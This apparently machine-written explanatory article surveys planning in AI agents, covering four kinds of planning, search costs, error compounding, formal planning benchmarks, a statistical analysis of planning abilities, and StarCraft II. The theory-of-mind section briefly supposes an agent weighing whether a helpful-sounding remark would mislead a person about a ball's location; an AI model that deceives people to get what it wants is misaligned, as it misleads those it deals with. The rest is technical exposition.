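# Tactical, Strategic, Physical and Social Planning in AI Agents

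## Four kinds of planning and what each requires

Planning means choosing actions before taking them, based on their expected effect on a goal. It has been a subject of artificial intelligence since the field began, and it has become more important in practice as companies use language models as agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. An agent that books a trip, a robot that clears a table and a program that runs a shop for a year all have to plan, but what they have to foresee differs a great deal. A plan can be a fixed sequence of actions or a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation that may arise.

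The division of planning into tactical, strategic, physical and social comes from *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). After a workshop at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in October 2009, Adams and colleagues charted 14 broad areas of competence that a machine would need to have the general abilities of an adult human. They list the four kinds under "Planning" without defining them. They call the chart an intuitive aid to thinking up test tasks and don't claim it is rigorous. They advocate testing across many competencies rather than using any particular list. They give example tasks for several of the areas, but none for planning.

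These are working definitions. Tactical planning is choosing the next few actions toward a goal that is already set. Strategic planning is choosing and revising intermediate goals, and deciding how to use resources, when the payoff comes late. Physical planning deals with actions constrained by space, bodies, objects and forces. Social planning depends on what other agents believe, want and will do in response.

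### Two axes in one list

The four words answer two different questions. "Tactical" and "strategic" describe how far ahead the agent looks, its planning horizon. "Physical" and "social" describe what the plan is about. A union organiser who spends a year winning over a workforce is planning strategically and socially at once, and nothing in the definitions forces a choice between the labels. *Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's 2023 textbook on artificial intelligence, treats the matter this way: planning horizon and number of agents are two of the ten dimensions along which its agents vary. An everyday grid looks like this:

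| | Physical | Social |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical** | Carrying a full tray across a crowded kitchen | Picking the moment to ask a colleague to swap shifts |
| **Strategic** | Renovating a house while living in it | Building support among neighbours, over a year, for a new playground |

In the 2012 chart, "social" also appears under attention and "physical" under reasoning, which suggests that these two terms are labels for a domain. The chart lists some things that planning clearly needs in other columns. Subgoal creation and deferred gratification are under motivation, and theory of mind (the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes and wants) is under the modelling of self and others.

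The grid has no column for plans that are neither physical nor social, such as plans for a mathematical proof or a household budget. Its two columns also overlap. For example, two people carrying a sofa down a staircase have to think about both the banister and each other.

"Tactical" and "strategic" were military terms first. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz defined tactics as the use of armed forces in an engagement and strategy as the use of engagements for the purpose of the war. In the 1920s, Soviet officers added an operational level between the two, at which a commander links battles into a campaign, and the US Army adopted it into its doctrine in 1982. Management writers borrowed the terms but changed their order, so in a company "operational" planning usually means the day-to-day bottom layer, with "tactical" in the middle. The two-way split therefore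 simplifies a scale that practitioners divide into three levels, though they don't always draw the boundaries in the same places.

The number of steps before a reward also depends on what counts as a step. *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a dog that comes when its owner calls. The reward is immediate if "come and get a treat" is one step, but many steps away if each paw placement is a step. Step counts and minutes are therefore poor boundaries between tactics and strategy. A better test is whether the agent has to choose its own intermediate goals and act on them for a while before it learns whether they were good.

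The word "strategic" can also mislead because game theorists use it for reasoning about other agents who are themselves reasoning. The textbook uses it this way too, when it describes reasoning "strategically about other agents". Under the definitions above, this is social planning, and it can involve just one move, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Adams and colleagues described a test that combines most of these kinds of planning. They based it on the doubt of Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot must knock, explain itself to the householder, find the kitchen and the supplies, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. In their words, it must plan "at a host of levels", from the path of the gripper to the brewing sequence. Pouring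 from an unfamiliar pot takes tactical and physical planning. Deciding whether to ask about the filters or search the cupboards takes social planning, at least if the owner is watching. The test involves little strategic planning because, although the robot sets some intermediate goals of its own, it finishes in perhaps half an hour and doesn't have to give up anything now for a benefit next month.

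Later capability lists mostly don't divide planning into these four kinds. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) have nine scales, none of them for planning. They put scheduling under problem-solving, movement planning under manipulation and long-horizon objectives under robotic intelligence, and they give social interaction its own scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, puts planning among the executive functions, alongside inhibition and cognitive flexibility, and treats social cognition as a composite faculty that draws on several others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) lists planning as one narrow ability, with a one-line definition, in a scheme of ten broad ones. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) groups planning with mental simulation and spatial navigation,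 which ties it to the physical domain, and also keeps social cognition separate. These groupings can't establish whether planning is one ability or several, which depends on how test scores vary together.

### States, actions and the cost of looking ahead

Formally, a planning problem consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule, and a goal. The transition rule gives the state that results from taking a particular action in a particular state. The goal is a condition on the final state, and a solution is any sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one that satisfies it.

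*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on robots whose behaviour people can verify, uses the instruction "bring the red book on the table to the sofa". The state consists of true-or-false statements, such as "the book is on the table" and "the robot is holding the book". The action "pick up" could then apply only when the robot is at the table with an empty hand, and make the first statement false and the second true. The robot reaches the goal in four actions by walking to the table, picking up the book, walking to the sofa and putting the book down. Such descriptions are compact, since thirty statements can distinguish 2³⁰ states, a little over a billion. If actions succeed only some of the time, the transition rule gives probabilities, and if outcomes can be better or worse, numerical rewards replace the simple goal.

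An agent can get by in such a world without much planning. A greedy policy picks whatever action looks best now. Lookahead instead evaluates states several steps away before choosing the present action. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a February 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes an experiment that distinguishes the two. People moved through a network of points, gaining or losing some reward with every move. The experimenters designed the network so that a greedy policy would fail, because the best route ran through large losses to reach later gains.

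Lookahead requires far more computation as the number of steps grows, because K options at each of N steps give Kᴺ possible sequences. With ten options per step, five steps give 10⁵ sequences and fifty steps give 10⁵⁰. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would finish the five-step set in a ten-thousandth of a second, but would need about 3 × 10³³ years for the fifty-step set.

Now suppose someone gives the agent ten correct subgoals, each five steps from the last. The agent searches 10⁵ sequences to reach each subgoal, for a total of 10 × 10⁵, or 10⁶. This reduces the work by a factor of 10⁴⁴, and the agent never looks more than five steps ahead. Every stretch between two subgoals is a tactical problem that a modest search can solve. The list of subgoals made the fifty-step problem solvable, and in this sense strategy is largely the choice of subgoals.

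The planner still has to find the subgoals. If it has ten candidates at each of the ten stages, there are 10¹⁰ possible chains, and testing each chain at 10⁶ sequences apiece comes to 10¹⁶ sequences, which is 34 orders of magnitude fewer than the blind search. This estimate also assumes that the subgoals are correct, meaning that each is reachable from the one before and none undoes what an earlier one achieved. For example, painting the stepladder and painting the ceiling may both be sensible subgoals, but if the ladder is painted first, it can't be used for the ceiling until it dries. A wrong subgoal is hard to notice because an agent with good tactics reaches it efficiently and only then finds that the final goal is further off than before.

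People seem to save computation in much the same way. In the experiment with gains and losses, they cut off unpromising branches and broke the task into a hierarchy of subtasks. In another experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues review, participants traced the most rewarding path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen. They preferred to look less far ahead, or to recalculate less often, than to calculate less precisely. In a variant of tic-tac-toe with about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, expert players searched further ahead than novices.

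Robot builders use the same method explicitly. *Physical AI* (2026) describes hierarchical planning as splitting an objective into subgoals and reusing existing policies for familiar low-level movements. *OntoPlan* (2026), a system for robot tasks, divides the work further. One component formulates conditions, then a language model puts them in order as subgoals and passes them to a planner that works in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The prompt describes the model as "an ARRANGER, not a planner" and forbids it to add intermediate steps. By the definitions above, ordering subgoals is still part of strategy, but the larger choice of which subgoals to have is made before the model receives them.

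### Errors over a long plan

A good plan can still fail in the doing. Suppose an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time, that the errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. It then completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is about 37%. Its even chance of success runs out at 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138, so at low error rates the length of task an agent can manage grows in inverse proportion to how often it slips. (METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures something related in its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.)

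This calculation has a gloomy reputation, and its weak point is the assumption that every error is final. Let the agent notice and repair some share of its errors before they do harm. With nine in ten repaired, the rate of fatal errors drops from 1% to 0.1% a step, and the picture changes:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
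| Half | 61% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 61% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 99% | 95% |

Over long tasks, catching mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. *Agent Design Space* gives a similar example, in which a delivery robot that meets a person in a corridor may do better to act quickly and recover from a poor move than to stand still computing the best one.

The table's figures are calculated, not measured from any real agent. Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads its instructions at step three may carry the misreading through every later step, and checking its work against the same misreading won't reveal the problem. Many other errors are harmless. Repairing an error takes additional steps and isn't always possible. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but a robot can't undo a coffee spill, and a negotiator can't make the other side forget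 a broken promise. For this reason alone, the same underlying model would probably look more dependable in software than in a kitchen.

The harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, can catch some of the model's mistakes. It can run tests after each change or keep notes that the model would otherwise lose. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should test the model and harness together, but they acknowledge that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

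### What the agent cannot see

Agents often don't know what state they are in, though both calculations assumed they do. Under partial observability, an agent cannot see the full state of its world and must infer it. According to *Agent Design Space*, this uncertainty probably does more than any other dimension to make reasoning complex. A robot looking down a corridor can't tell from the view alone which corridor it is, or who is behind the doors. A tutoring program sees a student's answers but not what the student knows, and a right answer may be a lucky guess.

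The right action now depends on what the agent observes along the way, so a fixed sequence of actions no longer suffices. With five steps, ten options at each step and two possible observations after each action, a plan must specify one action for the start, two for the situations after the first observation, then four, eight and sixteen, which makes 31 in all. There are 10³¹ such plans, compared with 10⁵ when the agent could see everything. Some actions are now worth taking purely for the information they provide. In the textbook's example, a doctor who has time for one test before treating the patient plans in two stages, first choosing a test and then choosing a treatment based on the result.

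Physical planning adds the difficulty of choosing among infinitely many options, such as the angles from which a gripper can approach a book. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* describes the usual arrangement, known as task and motion planning, which works on two levels. The upper level picks a sequence of actions, such as "pick up the book, carry it to the sofa", and the lower level searches for grasps, body positions and collision-free movements to carry it out. The two levels have to exchange information. If a vase in front of the book blocks every grasp, the lower-level search fails, and the upper plan needs a new step to move the vase. Planning time is also limited, because stopping isn't always safe. A robot that stops abruptly when someone steps into its path still has momentum, and a person walking behind it may run into it.

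In social planning, much of the hidden state is in other people's heads, and the transition rule depends on what they decide. According to *Agent Design Space*, an agent can ignore this and treat others as part of nature if its actions won't change theirs. A pedestrian can treat distant traffic this way, but not a driver who has slowed down to see whether she will cross. When others do respond, an opponent can exploit a predictable plan, so the best policy often involves acting at random. Agents on the same side have to coordinate, and even agents with no interest in each other can conflict, as when two booking programs try to reserve the last hotel room.

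Theory of mind lets a planner predict such responses, and an example task from Adams and colleagues shows its simplest form. Sam watches Ben put a red ball in a red box. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and Sam comes back. The task is to say where Sam thinks the ball is, which requires modelling his false belief. An agent planning to get the ball for itself must also work out where Sam will look first, what he will conclude when he finds the red box empty, and whether a helpful-sounding remark would mislead him. Each of those steps also changes what Sam believes about the agent. Kuperwajs and colleagues list as an open question how people consider the knowledge and strategies of others when thinking many steps ahead, so anyone building a machine to do this has no settled account of the human skill to copy.

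## Formal planning puzzles and whether planning is one ability

Puzzles written in a formal language leave out most of these complications. The planner sees the whole state, every action works as described, and nobody else is acting. That makes them a poor substitute for a kitchen or a negotiation, but a program can check any answer, and researchers can vary one source of difficulty at a time. This lets them test whether systems that do well at one part of planning also do well at the others.

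### A puzzle with three blocks

Blocksworld is one of the oldest of these puzzles. A hand rearranges blocks on a table, and the rules are short enough to fit in a prompt. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of reasoning errors, reprints the rules as worded in PlanBench, a 2023 test of language models. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, or unstack one from another. It holds one block at a time and can take only a block that is "clear", meaning nothing is on top of it.

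Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. In the planning language PDDL, the starting state is a list of facts: C is on A, A and B are on the table, C and B are clear, and the hand is empty. Anything not listed counts as false.

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, give the usual definition of an action as three lists of facts. The preconditions, pre(a), must hold before the action. The add effects, add(a), become true, and the delete effects, del(a), stop being true. An action is possible in state s if s contains all of pre(a), and the next state is

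s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which means the old facts minus the deleted ones, plus the added ones. Unstacking C from A, for example, requires that C is on A, that C is clear and that the hand is empty. It deletes all three facts and adds two, that the hand holds C and that A is clear. A plan for the whole tower takes six actions:

| Step | Action | Must be true first | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
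| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Hand holds C | C is on the table and clear, hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C and clear, hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
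| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B and clear, hand is empty |

A checking program goes through the plan one action at a time, updating the list of facts as it goes. It rejects the plan if an action's precondition is missing or if the final state lacks any of the goal facts. The standard checker, VAL, accepts any valid plan, so nobody has to write a reference plan. Checking takes one pass through the plan, whereas finding a plan can take a long search.

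Even in this small puzzle, a planner that starts with whichever half of the goal is closest will do extra work. B and C are both clear at the start, so the hand can put B on C in two actions and satisfy half the goal. But that buries A under both of them, so the hand then has to take the tower apart. Planning researchers call this puzzle the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman.

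### From failure to near parity with classical planners

PlanBench tests language models on such problems written in English. One early set had 600 problems with three to five blocks, according to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements, so a computer can search them all almost instantly. Another PlanBench version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the same rules but renames the objects and the relations between them, according to *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026). The renaming stops a model from relying on what it has read about blocks.

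*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that models from 2023 could not reliably solve even the simplest planning tasks, and that some early models solved none once the names were removed. Several researchers concluded that language models can't plan. The next generation did better by writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) to solve a Mystery problem. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a classical planner, in five domains. The models did well on simple tasks but struggled when the plan had to coordinate resources.

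Corrêa and his co-authors have since revised their paper to include models from early 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their Blocksworld problems go up to 477 blocks and more than 1,000 steps, compared with five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a plan counted only if VAL accepted it. Three classical planners, which search the state space using general rules of thumb, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

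GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. GPT-5's score fell to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only to 231.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
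|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (directing planetary rovers) | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting and using tools) | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
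| Sum | 253 | 245 | 231 |

The planners' total of 253 overstates their performance because it uses the best planner for each domain, chosen after the results were known. A lead of 11 tasks over the best single planner is also small. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with real ones, which suggests that chance alone can change these scores by several tasks, so "about level" is a fair description.

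Memory of familiar puzzles explains only part of this. Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, even with scrambled names. It never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, yet on those four it lost only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved with real names.

GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic. To finish a plan of that length half the time, an agent that can't repair its errors can make only about one error per 2,500 steps. But a long plan doesn't necessarily take much foresight. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up, which needs at most four actions per block and no lookahead. Sokoban takes more foresight because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push into a corner can ruin the task many moves later. The classical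 planners are still well ahead in Sokoban and Rovers.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and the classical planner Fast Downward on 48 problems in Blocksworld and 48 in Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms. GPT-5.2 solved all of them, while Fast Downward solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers. The researchers chose the problems to be hard for classical planners and allowed five minutes for each. A simple procedure also solves the problems in each domain, so a system that knows the procedure can skip the search on which Fast Downward ran out of time.

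Corrêa and colleagues accepted valid plans of any length. Classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one. They also run on a single processor core and typically finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the weaker language models in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

### Greedy choice against lookahead

Recipes don't help in an unfamiliar problem, where the agent has to work out what each choice leads to. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are bad at this for a structural reason, which is that a model reasoning step by step follows a greedy policy. They compare this policy with lookahead in a setting where nothing is hidden.

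Their main tests use knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts. A film links to its director, for instance, and the director to a birthplace, so "Where was the director of this film born?" takes two hops. For each question, the experimenters gave the agent a piece of the graph that was sure to contain a path to the answer. They held the model and the surrounding software fixed and varied only the rule for choosing the next hop:

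- *Single step*, the greedy policy, takes the hop with the highest immediate score.
- *Beam search* keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far.
- *Lookahead* simulates two steps from each option and adds up the scores.
- *FLARE*, the researchers' own method, runs 16 simulations of up to three steps and has a language model judge whole paths. It uses those judgments to revise the value of the first hop, takes that hop and then plans again.

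They also identified traps, which are first hops that score near the top but lead to a dead end or a much longer route, even though a good alternative exists. The accuracy figures below are averaged over four models and two agent frameworks on ComplexWebQuestions, the hardest of three question sets. The other columns combine all three sets.

| Rule | Correct answers | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
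|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

As questions required more hops, accuracy fell steeply for the single-step rule, almost as steeply for beam search, and more slowly with lookahead. Beam search chose traps more often than the single-step rule because it considers more paths but ranks them by the same short-sighted scores. Mistakes on the first hop accounted for most of the lost accuracy. The rules performed equally well when the experimenters forced a correct first hop, and all of them failed after a forced trap.

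A short proof shows the same thing. Suppose action a scores slightly higher than action b but leads to no reward, while b leads to a reward of M one step later. The greedy policy always takes a and gets no reward, however large M is. Beam search also fails if there are enough actions like a to fill the beam. An agent that looks one step past its current action sees the reward and takes b.

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on lookahead. If rewards lie just beyond the k steps an agent can look ahead, the agent can miss at least ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ of them in a task of H steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 100 steps, an agent that looks two steps ahead can miss 33 rewards, and one that looks nine steps ahead can miss nine.

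The experiment is good evidence against choosing actions by local scores, but weaker evidence against reasoning, because its setup assumes that reasoning is greedy. The main models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, date from 2024 and don't reason at length before they answer. A model that does can try a sequence of actions in its own text, find a dead end and go back, which is a form of lookahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its allowed reasoning tokens on the scrambled puzzles.

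One of the paper's own results also suggests this. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. The planning horizons were also short, since most questions in ComplexWebQuestions take two to four hops.

Still, the choice of rule mattered a lot for those models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored higher with FLARE than the much larger GPT-4o did with the single-step rule in five of six comparisons, and a tenth of a point lower in the sixth.

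### Eight questions about one puzzle

A score for whole plans doesn't show why a plan failed. The model may have misjudged which actions were possible, lost track of the state or missed a necessary subgoal. ACPBench therefore tests such skills separately, with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions in 13 domains. When Kokel and colleagues first ran it, GPT-4o got 78.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview got 87.3%. Both did worst at judging whether a proposed plan was valid.

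A later version, ACPBench-Hard, removes the answer options, so that a model has to produce the answer itself. It has eight subtasks, which look like this when applied to the three blocks in their starting position:

| Subtask | Question | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | Unstack C from A; pick up B |
| Progression | What changes if the hand unstacks C? | It now holds C and A is clear; C is no longer on A or clear, and the hand is no longer empty |
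| Validation | Which is the first impossible step in a plan that begins "pick up A"? | Step 1, because C is on A |
| Justification | Which steps could this plan do without? | Any detour, such as picking B up and putting it straight back |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Unstack C from A |
| Reachability | Which fact can never become true? | C is on C |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become possible? | Stack C on C |
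| Landmarks | What must become true in every successful plan? | A is clear |

A program can answer the applicability question by checking each action once. Reachability and landmark questions are harder because they depend on everything that could happen later. Both are PSPACE-hard in general, so every known method can take exponentially longer as problems grow, and the examples here are easy only because the puzzle is tiny.

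### Different difficulties or different abilities

Planning could be a single ability even if scores are uneven across tasks, because some tasks are harder than others. Most pupils, for example, do worse at long division than at addition. If the pupils who are best at addition are also best at division, one ability and two levels of difficulty explain the results. A second ability is needed to explain them when the rankings differ, with some pupils strong at addition and weak at division and others the reverse.

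*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each pattern. It tested 12 models both on writing a whole plan for using software tools and on choosing the next one to three actions after seeing what had happened so far. All 12 did worse on whole plans. GPT-4o got 57.6% of the next-action cases right but only 19.5% of the whole plans, while GPT-5 got 77.4% and 74.5%. However, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both tasks, with a correlation of 0.98 when calculated from the published scores.

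The results were different for impossible tasks, where the right response is to say that no plan will work. When the researchers removed a necessary tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 16% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 72%, although Claude scored far higher on whole plans (64.1% against 36.5%). Noticing an impossible task may be a separate skill, or companies may train some models to refuse more readily than others. A language model graded the plans, so the scores include any errors it made.

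Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested statistically whether planning is one ability. They took 130 questions from each of the eight ACPBench-Hard subtasks, 1,040 in all, and gave them to open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered under three conditions: directly, after reasoning, and inside a harness where they could keep notes in files on states they had visited and dead ends they had found.

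The researchers analysed the answers with item response theory, a method that psychometricians developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Here each combination of a model and a condition counts as one test-taker. With a single ability θ and a difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

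When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half, and it rises towards one as ability grows. With two abilities, there are two obvious ways to combine them. In a compensatory model, the abilities add up, and d is the difficulty of the question:

p = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d).

In a noncompensatory model, a correct answer needs both, so the probabilities multiply:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a test-taker has abilities of 2 and −1, and a question's difficulties are all zero. If the abilities add (the compensatory case), the probability of a correct answer is σ(1), or 0.73. If both are necessary (the noncompensatory case), it is σ(2) × σ(−1), which is 0.88 × 0.27, or 0.24. Raising the stronger ability from 2 to 4 increases the compensatory probability to 0.95 but the noncompensatory one only to 0.26, and the latter can't exceed 0.27 unless the weaker ability also rises.

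The noncompensatory model with two abilities fitted best by the researchers' main criteria. They named each ability based on the subtasks that depended on it. *Operational reasoning* covers what is possible now and what an action changes, and matters most for applicability, progression and validation. *Structural enumeration* covers what could or must happen anywhere in the problem, and matters most for reachability, action reachability and landmarks.

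Larger models were much better at operational reasoning but barely better at structural enumeration, with coefficients of +4.34 and +0.07 in a regression on the logarithm of model size. Reasoning before answering raised the estimate for operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered the estimate for structural enumeration by 0.39. The note-taking harness changed them by +1.97 and -1.19. If this pattern held generally, bigger models and longer reasoning would keep improving operational reasoning, but weak structural enumeration would still limit overall planning ability.

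### Supplying the missing search

Huang and colleagues then tried to find where models go wrong on the structural questions. For some runs, they had a classical planner work out which facts were reachable and added the full list to the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on reachability rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. A partial list lowered it to 36.9%, and unrelated text of the same length made no difference. The model was evidently better at using the results of a complete search than at doing the search itself.

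The benefit was mostly confined to reachability. Action reachability rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%, and landmarks fell from 53.8% to 52.3%. Landmarks reached 65.4% when the model could review its failures and try again.

In another test, Qwen3.5-27B wrote programs to do the search. Its accuracy on reachability fell to 35.4%, mainly because the programs described the puzzle wrongly and searched the wrong set of states. Whenever a program's search was correct, the final answer was correct too. This may be less of a problem for stronger models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 almost always produced usable PDDL from English descriptions in most classical settings, though their versions didn't always match the original problem. A frontier agent could then pass the problem to a classical planner.

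### How strong the evidence for two abilities is

A model with more abilities nearly always fits the data better, so the comparison must penalise complexity. Huang and colleagues used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, for which lower values are better. With k parameters, likelihood L and sample size n, AIC is 2k − 2 ln L and BIC is k ln n − 2 ln L. They also measured error on answers held back from the fitting.

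| Abilities | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,089 | 21,244.7 | 21,459.5 | 0.3571 |
| Two, adding up | 2,178 | 23,032.8 | 23,462.3 | 0.3528 |
| Two, both needed | 2,178 | 20,978.2 | 21,407.8 | 0.3249 |
| Four, all needed | 4,356 | 24,773.3 | 25,632.4 | 0.3194 |

The BIC result depends on an unusual choice of sample size, n = 9. The paper never defines n, but its value can be calculated from the table because BIC minus AIC equals k(ln n − 2). For one ability, the difference is 214.8 and k is 1,089, so ln n − 2 is 0.197 and n is 9. According to the paper's appendix, these figures come from an earlier analysis of nine models under three conditions, so n is probably the number of models.

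A sample size of 10 instead of 9 would have reversed the result. Moving from one ability to two adds 1,089 parameters and improves the fit, measured as −2 ln L, by 2,444.5, or about 2.245 per added parameter. BIC's penalty for each parameter is ln n, which is 2.197 when n is 9 and 2.303 when n is 10. Counting each model and condition separately gives a sample of 27, and counting every answer gives 28,080. With either number, a single ability has the better BIC by a wide margin.

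Two abilities still give a better AIC, whose penalty doesn't depend on n. They also do better on the held-out test, which is probably the better guide because it measures prediction directly. The gain is modest, though, with the typical probability the model gave the actual outcome rising from about 70% with one ability to about 72% with two. The held-out error keeps falling slightly with three and four abilities, and the paper doesn't report how much it varied between rounds of testing. So there is decent evidence for more than one ability, but weaker evidence for exactly two.

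The comparison is even weaker evidence on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. In the compensatory formula as the paper prints it, the two abilities always appear as a sum, so the formula makes the same predictions for a test-taker with abilities of 2 and −1 as for one with a single ability of 1. It is equivalent to the one-ability model with extra parameters, and so could not fit much better. A fair test would use a formula that weights the abilities differently for each subtask, but the paper doesn't include one.

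The flat line for structural enumeration also needs careful reading, because it shows an estimated ability rather than raw scores. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% on the reachability questions and 53.8% on the landmark questions. The paper's overall figures with reasoning on are 28.5% and 29.3%, so smaller models presumably did much worse. The noncompensatory formula can attribute gains in raw scores to operational reasoning and leave the structural enumeration estimate unchanged. Action reachability can't show much improvement either way, since nearly every model scored close to zero on it.

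The format of the questions also matters. On action-reachability questions, models scored 63% when answering yes or no, where guessing gives 50%, and 69% when choosing from four options, where guessing gives 25%. When they had to write the answer themselves, they scored 2.8%. They could often recognise an impossible action that they couldn't come up with. The difference between the two abilities may therefore be partly the difference between checking a candidate answer and finding one.

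Huang and colleagues note that they tested no frontier models, such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, and that larger models may have structural abilities that the smaller ones lack. Corrêa's results make that plausible, because Gemini 3.1 Pro could hardly have solved 15 large Sokoban puzzles without some ability to recognize dead ends. Nobody has yet repeated the analysis of the eight subtasks with frontier models.

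Neither ability is one of the four kinds of planning. Operational reasoning resembles tactical planning because it deals with the next step, but it covers knowing what an action does, not choosing a good one. Structural enumeration resembles strategic planning because a landmark is a subgoal that every plan must reach, but it doesn't involve allocating scarce resources or revising goals while the benefit is still distant. The puzzles contain no forces, moving bodies or other agents with beliefs, so the study can't show whether physical or social planning is a separate ability. Testing whether planning is separate from theory of mind requires a different kind of experiment, in which the agent has someone to persuade.

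## StarCraft II: tactics and strategy in one game

StarCraft II, a video game from Blizzard Entertainment, keeps running while a player thinks, unlike a planning puzzle whose blocks stay put until the agent moves them. The player also faces an opponent who acts at the same time, mostly out of sight.

Two players each start with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to pay for more workers, buildings, research and soldiers. A player who loses every building loses the game, often after about ten minutes. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains the players' terms for the two levels of the game. "Micro" is the control of individual units, such as pulling a damaged one out of range before it dies, and is tactical planning over a few seconds. "Macro" is the management of the economy, technology and make-up of the army, and is strategic. For example, a second base uses resources that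 could buy soldiers now, and it repays its cost only minutes later, if the opponent hasn't attacked in the meantime.

Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to send scouts to find out what their opponent is doing. As in rock-paper-scissors, no army is best against every other. Choosing what to build therefore also involves guessing what the opponent is building, which is social planning.

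### Imitation and a league of opponents

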